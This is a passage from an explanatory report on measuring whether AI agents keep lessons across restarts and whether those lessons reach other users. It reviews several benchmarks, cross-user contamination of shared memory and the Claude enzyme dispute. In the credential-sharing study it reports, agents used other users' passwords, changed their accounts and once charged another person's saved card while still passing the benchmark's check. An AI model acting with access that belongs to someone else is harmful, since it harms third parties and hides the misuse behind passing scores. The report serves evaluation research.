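| None | 68.1 | 66.0 | 6.1 |
| From failures | 71.0 | 71.9 | 6.3 |
| From successes | 72.2 | 70.5 | 5.4 |
| From both | 73.2 | 72.4 | 5.5 |

The improvement from 68.1 to 73.2 per cent is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, since the researchers compared the same requests under each condition. The differences in accuracy between the three kinds of notes could be due to chance, but the differences in how the agent worked were clearer. It found more of the right tools with notes from failures and needed fewer turns with notes from successes.

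One example suggests what the notes changed. A user preparing a class presentation wanted a fact about the number 42, some links on diversity and inclusion, and a sentence using the word "excellent". Without notes, the agent made one vague search, found only a dictionary and invented plausible links. With notes, it searched separately for each item and found a tool for each. The system had worked out this advice from its own attempts, and the advice still helped with later requests. A person could have given it the same advice in one line, much as people supplied the skills in SkillsBench.

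### Full records and written summaries

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes all three main conditions of the restart test in a household simulation, where agents complete chores by choosing actions from a list. In two conditions, an agent practised on two related basic chores, such as putting a cup on a table, before attempting each of 100 advanced chores, such as tidying a room. It had the full record of its practice in one condition and only a short summary it had written in the other. In the third, it attempted the advanced chores without practice.

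These are average success rates over four harnesses, in per cent:

| Model | No practice | Full record | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 5.0 | 35.0 | 33.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 10.8 | 34.5 | 26.8 |

The full record corresponds to a session that stays open, and the summary to a restart with notes. Across both models, the summaries preserved about five-sixths of the improvement on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.6-Terra in Codex succeeded on 52 per cent of chores with the full record and 26 per cent with the summary. In Hermes, the same model succeeded on 16 per cent with the full record and 34 per cent with the summary. Each figure comes from 100 chores, so the margin of error is about 10 points, which is smaller than either gap.

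The test conditions made the summaries easier to use than they would normally be. Each summary covered only two practice chores, chosen for their relevance, and was always in the context. An office assistant with six months of notes would first have to find the right one. Practice may also have taught the agents how the simulator works, which would help with any chore.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience helps agents with machine learning research. Five agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting electricity demand, with 30 minutes per problem. In one condition, the agent resumed the same session and working folder for every problem, while in the other it started each problem with a new session and a clean folder.

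The study measured the quality of the final solution and also how soon good solutions appeared. For the second measure, the researchers averaged the best score so far over the whole time budget $B$:

$$U = \frac{1}{B}\int_0^B \text{best}(t)\,dt$$

If an agent has 30 minutes, submits a solution worth 80 points after 10 minutes, and never improves it, it gets $80 \times 20/30 \approx 53.3$. If it submits the same solution after 5 minutes, it gets about 66.7. The measure can therefore rise by about 13 points even though the solution is the same.

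The table gives the average gains from keeping the session, in points out of 100.

| Agent | Search efficiency | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents searched more efficiently with a history, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions. Most of its advantage came from finding equations and forecasting energy use, two of the nine kinds of problem. On the other seven, its average gain was about 1 point.

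Much of the efficiency came from a quicker start. Kimi K3 produced its first working solution after 9.5 minutes with a history and 18.7 minutes without one. The agents with a history led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time budget but by only 1.2 points at the deadline, so a history would be far more useful to someone who needs an answer quickly.

Because the agents resumed their sessions, these gains have the same limit as those in Continual Learning Bench. Qin and colleagues therefore ran another experiment on the energy forecasting problems, starting a new session for each one. The agent received either summary cards it had written about earlier problems in the series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards.

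Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards improved the first solution for three of the four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but lowered their search efficiency. For Sonnet 4.6, relevant cards made the first solution worse and raised search efficiency. In the final results, relevant cards had little advantage over unrelated ones, and for GPT-5.6-Sol they did worse. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of card gave similar final gains over no cards. Some of the benefit of notes may therefore come from general advice about how to do research, or from having any notes to read. A study that compared relevant notes only with no notes would not have shown this. However, these results come from only one series of problems.

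### A gain from a second try

The *Continual Learning Exam* looks like a direct test of learning on the job. Each of its 120 tasks has five assignments for the same professional role, such as maintaining a processor design, and later assignments build on earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The exam tested 17 systems twice, first with one submission per assignment and then with feedback after a failure and one chance to revise.

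Feedback and revision raised the assignment pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, rose from 42.2 to 47.7 per cent. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0 to 40.2 per cent.

These gains do not isolate persistence, because a second try helps even a system that retains nothing. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of passing each assignment and never learns. Since it has to pass one to reach the next, the average share it completes is

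$$\frac{0.6 + 0.6^2 + 0.6^3 + 0.6^4 + 0.6^5}{5} \approx 27.7\%$$

If the chance to revise raises its probability of passing to 65 per cent, the share becomes 32.8 per cent. This 5.2-point improvement is almost the same as the median in the exam, even though nothing carries over from one assignment to the next.

The low scores on later assignments are just as hard to interpret. With revision allowed, the median system passed the first assignment in 62.5 per cent of tasks but completed all five in 8.3 per cent. An agent with a 62.5 per cent chance of passing each assignment would complete all five 9.5 per cent of the time, so the drop doesn't show that the agents were forgetting what they had learned. The later assignments also have longer checklists, so the agents could have been learning a little while the work got harder, or learning nothing.

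The systems kept their memories and skills from task to task in both runs, so comparing the runs can't show how much these helped. The *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that this would require a separate comparison in which the harness is reset to its initial state before each task, while the model, feedback and budgets stay the same.

### Other explanations for a change in score

Comparing performance on the same task with and without a history controls for tasks getting easier over time, but task order can still affect what the history contains. An agent may draw a useful lesson from a typical first problem but a misleading one from an unusual first problem. Asawa and colleagues therefore shuffled the tasks within each variant between runs where the sequence allowed it. The *Continual Learning Exam* gave every system the tasks in the same fixed order, so a different order might change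 its results.

A test can miss learning if its tasks are too hard or too easy. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could transfer experience between tasks in Minecraft. Many runs failed at collecting wood or making the first tools, so there was no way to tell whether the agents in those runs had learned anything about the later stages. Tasks that are too easy leave little room for improvement. In the research study, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had the best results without a history, so they may have had less room to improve than Sonnet 4.6.

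A model may recognise a public dataset and recall a solution from its training. This would raise its score from a fresh start, which could make the practice look useless. Recall could also make a quick first solution look like something the model learned from the previous task. Qin and colleagues gave well-known datasets neutral names for this reason.

The researchers repeated their main comparison three times with GPT-5.6-Sol, and the efficiency gain varied by up to 7.1 points between runs. They describe this variation as small relative to the overall effects. That is true for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6, which gained about 21 points, but the variation is larger than the average gains for GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.4. Because of this, and because the researchers ran the other agents only once in each condition, the finding that all five agents improved is less certain than it sounds.

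**Silent updates.** Many testers reach a model through its developer's servers, where the developer can replace it, as Cursor does with its coding model. If a tester measures the fresh score on Monday and the score with notes on Friday, the tester could mistake the effect of an update on Wednesday for learning. Choosing a fixed version helps where the developer offers one. Otherwise, the tester can alternate between the two conditions throughout the week and measure the fresh score again at the end.

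Files or other state may leak between runs that are supposed to be separate. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes agents that learn to operate phones. Fully restoring a phone takes several minutes, so the system usually returns to the home screen after each episode instead, which can leave files and clipboard contents for the next one. No local reset can undo effects outside the phone, such as a social media post. The researchers welcome some of this because real phones are untidy too, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of persistence.

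In Minecraft, a pickaxe left in the inventory could make an agent look more skilled. Song and colleagues reset the world and the inventory before each test and carried over only one declared thing, such as a file of notes or an updated model. They also compared experience from a related task with experience from an unrelated one, and with related experience in a shuffled order. Under these controls, related experience did not reliably improve performance. It did not help with either kind of tool, and a small gain with types of wood depended on one of the five runs.

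Leaks can also make the measured gain from learning too small. If a tester's "fresh" runs started in a folder with leftover scripts, like those that agents reused in Froger and colleagues' long sessions, the fresh runs would get some of the benefit of the history.

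## Testing whether a change reaches another user

If the office assistant still writes the day first in dates after a restart, the correction has lasted for the user who made it. A colleague who opens the same assistant on another account may still get the month first. The scope of a change is the set of users, or copies of the system, that it reaches. A restart test cannot measure scope because all its scores come from one user's account.

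Whether a change reaches other users usually depends on where the system stores it. A private note affects one user however long it lasts, while new weights normally reach everyone on that version. But a developer can train a separate version for one company, and notes that look private may be in a store that other people's agents can search, so a change's reach needs to be tested separately.

The effect of user A's history on user B can be written as

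$$g_{A \to B} = r_B^{\text{after A's practice}} - r_B^{\text{without A's practice}}$$

where $r_B$ is the score on tasks that B sets. The restart test measures $g_{A \to A}$. The effect on B may be zero when the effect on A is large, and it may be negative, because a lesson that suits A can be wrong for B.

### Adding a second account

In the invented restart example, the system passed 50 per cent of tasks when fresh and 62 per cent after a restart with its notes. The tester can extend the test by opening an account for a second user who has never practised and running the same tasks on it before and after the first user's practice. In this example, the system scores 50 per cent on the second account before the first user practises.

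| Second user's later score (%) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 50 | The improvement stayed with the first user |
| 56 | Part of the improvement reached the second user, or the difference is noise |
| 62 | The second user gets everything that the first user kept |
| 44 | The first user's lessons reached the second user and did harm, or the difference is noise |

If the score is 62, the tester can wipe the first user's notes and repeat the test. If the score falls to 50, the two accounts share notes. If it stays at 62, the change is probably in the weights or in a store the tester missed.

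A higher score may also have nothing to do with the first user, because the developer may have released a better model or trained it on thousands of other people's chats. To check for this, the tester can invent two arbitrary rules, such as two versions of the greengrocer's stock code, and toss a coin to decide which one the first user teaches. The tester then asks about both from the second account. If the model can give the version that the first user taught but not the other, a general upgrade cannot explain the result.

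In some of the test tasks, the two users should want different things. If both write to British customers, a leaked preference for putting the day first in dates improves the second user's letters and looks like a success. The leak shows up as an error only when the second user writes to customers who expect the month first, such as those in Boston.

### Notes that help somebody else

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* includes such a test. Its method, DualPM, keeps lessons from successes and failures, and had built up notes for four invented users. The researchers chose the two whose requests overlapped least. One was an information worker who mostly asked about email and news, and the other was an entertainment lover who mostly asked about games and music. The researchers gave each user the other's final notes. In one condition the notes did not change, and in another the system kept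 revising them as it handled the new user's requests. The table averages the results for the two users, and all figures except turns are percentages.

| Notes | Required tools found | Required tools tried | Required calls made correctly | Precision of calls | Turns | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 49.1 | 6.2 | 72.0 |
| User's own | 82.1 | 76.2 | 73.8 | 50.6 | 5.6 | 78.0 |
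| Other user's, frozen | 79.3 | 73.7 | 71.5 | 48.2 | 6.4 | 75.0 |
| Other user's, revised | 82.1 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 50.0 | 5.6 | 78.5 |

Notes from another user, which the system could not revise, raised the share of correct answers by 3 points, half as much as the current user's own notes did. With at most 400 requests in each condition, a 3-point difference could be chance. The current user's own notes also reduced the number of turns, but the other user's notes did not. When the system could revise the other user's notes, it did as well as with the current user's own. But it was then also learning from the current user's requests, so this result does not show how much the other user's notes helped.

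The researchers themselves copied the notes from one user to another, so their test measures whether one user's lessons would be useful to another. It doesn't show whether any product would pass those lessons on.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built ShareMem, a system that shares some of what it learns from one user with other users' agents. It stores two kinds of notes separately. "Experiences" describe how to do a task and which preferences to check, and they go into a pool that every user's agent can search. "Preferences" stay in the store of the user who holds them. In an office, for example, the pool might contain "check which date format the user wants before writing a letter", while "day before month" would stay private.

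The table compares five conditions. It shows what each one lets the agent use and how four models scored under it on MemoryCode, where an agent writes code that must follow rules a user set in earlier sessions. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Condition | What the agent can use | Qwen 3.6 | DeepSeek v4-flash | Gemma 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No long-term memory | 2.58 | 1.39 | 2.14 | 1.49 |
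| Pref | The user's own preferences | 59.84 | 77.46 | 56.91 | 64.12 |
| Local | The above and the user's own experiences | 66.41 | 78.37 | 56.24 | 68.07 |
| ShareMem | The above and other users' experiences | 69.32 | 78.53 | 57.63 | 69.01 |
| Share-all | The above and other users' preferences | 67.38 | 77.21 | 50.05 | 62.98 |

Most of the benefit came from a user's own preferences, which is unsurprising because the test measured whether code followed that user's rules. Adding other people's experiences to private memory raised scores by between 0.16 and 2.91 points.

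The gains were larger on Mind2Web, a set of tasks on recorded web pages. These tasks involve no personal preferences, so the researchers used only three of the conditions. Compared with private memory, shared memory raised the percentage of steps that agents got right by 2.35 to 4.10 points, depending on the model. Qwen gained the most, rising from 43.06 to 47.16 per cent.

Hu and colleagues' set-up favoured sharing, because they divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that one user had all the experience of a website and a different user faced the test tasks on it. When they spread the tasks more evenly, so that about half the test tasks were on sites the user already had experience of, Qwen's gain fell to 1.30 points. When nearly all the test tasks were on such sites, the gain was −0.13 points. Other people's experience seems to help mainly when users lack their own, so a firm whose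 staff all do the same work might gain little from pooling their experience.

The experience in the main Mind2Web test also came from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agents' own attempts, both successful and unsuccessful, the advantage of sharing over private memory shrank from 4.68 points to 0.31. This makes the result much weaker evidence that one agent's learning can help another user. A third benchmark, VitaBench 2.0, which simulates services such as deliveries and travel bookings, offers somewhat better evidence. The experiences came from the agents' own work, and sharing raised average success by 1.25 to 2.46 points. But the system learned only from tasks that the benchmark's grader had marked as fully successful. Kang and colleagues had an agent write skills from its own records, and those skills also depended on such labels.

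### When another user's notes do harm

Adding other users' preferences lowered the MemoryCode score of every model compared with ShareMem. The loss was about 2 points or less for Qwen and DeepSeek, 6 for Gemini and 7.6 for Gemma. Gemma scored 50.05, which was also well below its 56.24 with private memory alone.

There are two likely reasons. The agent may apply someone else's rule, or the extra preferences may crowd out the user's own, since each search returned ten entries and up to three could belong to other people. To check for misuse, Hu and colleagues had a language model examine the failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. It confirmed misuse in 10.7 per cent of Gemma's failures but in no more than 1.3 per cent for the other models. Misuse therefore doesn't easily explain Gemini's loss, unless the check missed many cases. It may have missed some, because it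 counted a case only if three repeated judgments agreed. The confirmed misuse occurred even though labels gave the source of each preference and the instructions forbade letting other users' rules override the current user's.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied systems without such labels. In their leading example, a hospital employee asks a shared agent to count last year's patients and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. A colleague who means the calendar year then asks the same question and gets the wrong number. Nobody attacked the system, and the stored rule was right for the person who gave it. Yang and colleagues call this unintentional cross-user contamination.

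One protocol compares the same task under two versions of the store, one clean and one that also contains a single earlier interaction with another user. It uses 34 such interactions, pairs each with up to three later tasks, and runs each pair three times. It includes only tasks that the agent, running GPT-4o, could do with a clean store. Two of the three datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records, and for these the agent could retrieve earlier questions together with the code that had answered them. The third simulates a Slack workspace, where every user's conversation stays in the agent's context.

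They sorted the contamination into three types:

- Semantic: the agent takes over someone's meaning for a word, as with "last year".
- Transformation: it takes over a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers.
- Procedural: it takes over a way of working, such as skipping messages that contain links when it counts how many each person has sent.

They also tried cleaning the notes by having a language model remove personal conventions from each interaction before the system stored it. If the model could not separate the conventions out, nothing was stored. The table gives the percentage of runs that went wrong because of the earlier interaction, first without cleaning and then with it.

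| | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59 → 28 | 89 → 63 | 83 → 0 |
| Transformation | 69 → 47 | 67 → 7 | 20 → 7 |
| Procedural | 44 → 41 | 64 → 50 | 67 → 7 |
| All types | 60 → 41 | 71 → 33 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning nearly solved the problem in Slack, where the store contained only conversation. It helped much less with the hospital records because it rewrote the text of a stored answer but not its code. If the code rounded costs, the next user's agent could copy the rounding. A procedural convention is even harder to remove because it shapes the whole program rather than a single line. In eICU, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers, which the second user would have no reason to question.

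The rates of 57 to 71 per cent are better read as the risk when a closely related request follows a misleading note. They do not show how often this would happen in an ordinary office, because Yang and colleagues designed each convention to cause an error if it was applied to someone else's task, and picked later tasks on related subjects. They also used a model from 2024.

How often a meeting of that kind leads to harm can vary enormously. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that share a store of passwords, and split the path to harm into three events. Another user's password reaches the agent's context ($E$), the agent acts with it ($B$), and the other user's account changes ($S$). The probability of harm is then

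$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

In a simulated world of apps with 99 users, searching the shared store returned another user's password for 84.7 per cent of the apps that tasks required, but the agents hardly ever used one. DeepSeek used one in none of 60 runs when the notes were worded as records of past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they were worded as facts about the current user.

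So and colleagues then created a worse case on purpose. They replaced the user's own password for one app with another user's and presented it as the user's record. Claude Sonnet 5 acted with it in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of those. Since every run contained the wrong password, the formula gives

$$1 \times \frac{31}{35} \times \frac{15}{31} \approx 0.43$$

The researchers compared notes that differed only in whether they named the password's owner. Across the models and tasks in this comparison, naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. A tag at the end of the line helped only some models, which may be why the source labels in Share-all did not protect Gemma. A note can also name the wrong owner, and much of the misuse returned when notes recorded the current user as the owner.

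A tester who looks only at the second user's score can miss this kind of harm. In 29 of the runs, the agent used another person's account and still passed the benchmark's official check. In one of these runs, it bought the correct earbuds but charged them to another person's saved card. A test of scope must therefore also check the first user's account.

Information can also spread between users without changing what the agent achieves. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 265 workplace scenarios that label each fact by whether it is appropriate for the task and by who may know it. Someone who schedules a meeting may need to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. The benchmark tests for leaks in the result, in messages between agents and in what the agents store. It covers agents with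 private memory, shared memory, both or neither.

Agents with memory were better at keeping to facts that suited the task, but they also let more facts reach people who should not have had them. Giving each user a separate agent reduced violations, largely because the agents shared less of everything, including what the task needed. Gupta and colleagues built the scenarios so that each could be solved perfectly without any leak, but every design they tried reduced usefulness along with violations. Some of the leaks are debatable, since human annotators agreed with the labels for who may know a fact in only 80.6 per cent of cases.

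### Finding out whether a chat entered the weights

A tester who runs a shared store can read its contents directly. Few people outside the company that developed a model can read its training data, so outsiders have to look for traces in the model itself. One method is to plant a canary, a string of text that a model is very unlikely to produce by chance.

The tester makes up, say, 1,000 random account numbers of the same form and picks one with a random draw. An ordinary user account mentions that number in its chats, and the other 999 stay in a drawer. When the developer releases its next model, the tester measures how probable the model finds each of the 1,000 numbers and ranks them. If the chats played no part in training, the planted number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so

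$$\Pr[\text{rank} \le k] = \frac{k}{1000}$$

If the tester ranks a thousand possible numbers by the probability the model gives each one, the planted number has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming first by coincidence. A rank of 400th would be no evidence that the model had learned it. Many products don't reveal these probabilities, but the tester can instead type the start of the number and see whether the model completes it.

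A model can also get the number from somewhere other than its weights, so the tester should use a number they have never published and query the model from a new account with memory and web search switched off.

A negative result is much harder to interpret. Developers may remove account numbers as personal data, or train on only a sample of chats. The model may have seen the number once among trillions of tokens and not retained it. The developer may also have used the chat in a way that didn't teach the model to reproduce its text, for example by keeping only the user's ratings. The chat may still be used to train a later model. Repeating the number in hundreds of chats makes detection more likely, but a model might still not retain something an ordinary user says only once. Testers can also plant other numbers on public web pages that developers are likely to collect. If the new model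 does not recognise those either, the test is probably too weak to show whether it was trained on the chats.

A marker string tests whether text got into the weights, but the invented stock code is a better test of whether a lesson did. The first user teaches the model how the code works, and after the next release a new account asks for the code for four plums without giving any examples.

Providers' statements mostly concern what they are allowed to do. For instance, users can't tell from OpenAI's setting for training on chats whether the company used a particular chat or whether that chat had any effect. Cursor's Tab is a clearer case because its users' choices change the weights they all share. A test using a marker string might well fail to detect that kind of learning, because the model can learn which suggestions people like without memorising what they typed.

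### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

In September 2026, a group of biologists wanted to know whether their chats had helped Anthropic make a discovery. The company had announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that about 950 agents analysed more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. The enzyme was already known. The agents flagged a repeating pattern in the DNA around it, which Anthropic compared to the pattern that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review report in *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that the company's experts do not know what the system does.

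Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been working for four years on the enzyme system Claude was reported to have discovered, and had not yet published. The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* adds that the team had used Anthropic's models regularly for three years. It reports that Mestre's main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on the team's work. Mestre also worried that the team's findings might be used to train later versions of the model.

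Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and reports that Anthropic said its molecular biology team has no access to them. If the statement is accurate, it rules out the most direct route from one user to another through the model's weights. But since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on the chats of users who permit this, so the statement may refer only to the model that ran the search.

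At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be partly true.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The agents found the pattern in the database by themselves | A model trained before the team's chats finds it too, given the same prompt and data |
| The team's chats had entered the weights | The model knows unpublished details of the team's work without access to the database |
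| Anthropic's scientists steered the search | The first prompt or later instructions point towards these enzymes |
| Someone at Anthropic had read the chats | Access records show that the team's transcripts were opened |

It is also unclear how far people steered the search. Anthropic's announcement says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". The company's technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes a search "without human intervention" followed by a phase in which the authors directed the analysis. Publishing the initial prompt and the agents' logs would do much to settle this.

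The resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence that the chats entered training, because the agents could plausibly have noticed the pattern without training on the chats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". A large search of viral DNA might well find the same repeats.

The dates would rule out training if the team first mentioned the repeats to Claude after the developer had finished collecting the model's training data. Mestre says the team knew of the repeats more than a year before the announcement, so the dates made public so far do not rule out training.

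The team's private nickname for the enzymes, "jumbotrons", would be a poor marker string even if the team used it in its chats. The enzymes occur in "jumbo phages", which are unusually large viruses, so a model might come up with the same pun. News stories have also printed the nickname since, so later models could learn it from them. Details that the team has not published would work better. The team could write down 20 true statements, each grouped with four false but equally plausible ones. An independent tester could then ask the model that ran the search to pick the true statement in each group, with no database or web access. Guessing would get about 4 of the 20 right. A score of 15 would be very hard to explain without a leak, unless a biologist who had never seen the team's work could do as well. A score of 4 would not rule out that the model had learned something from the chats that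 the questions did not cover.
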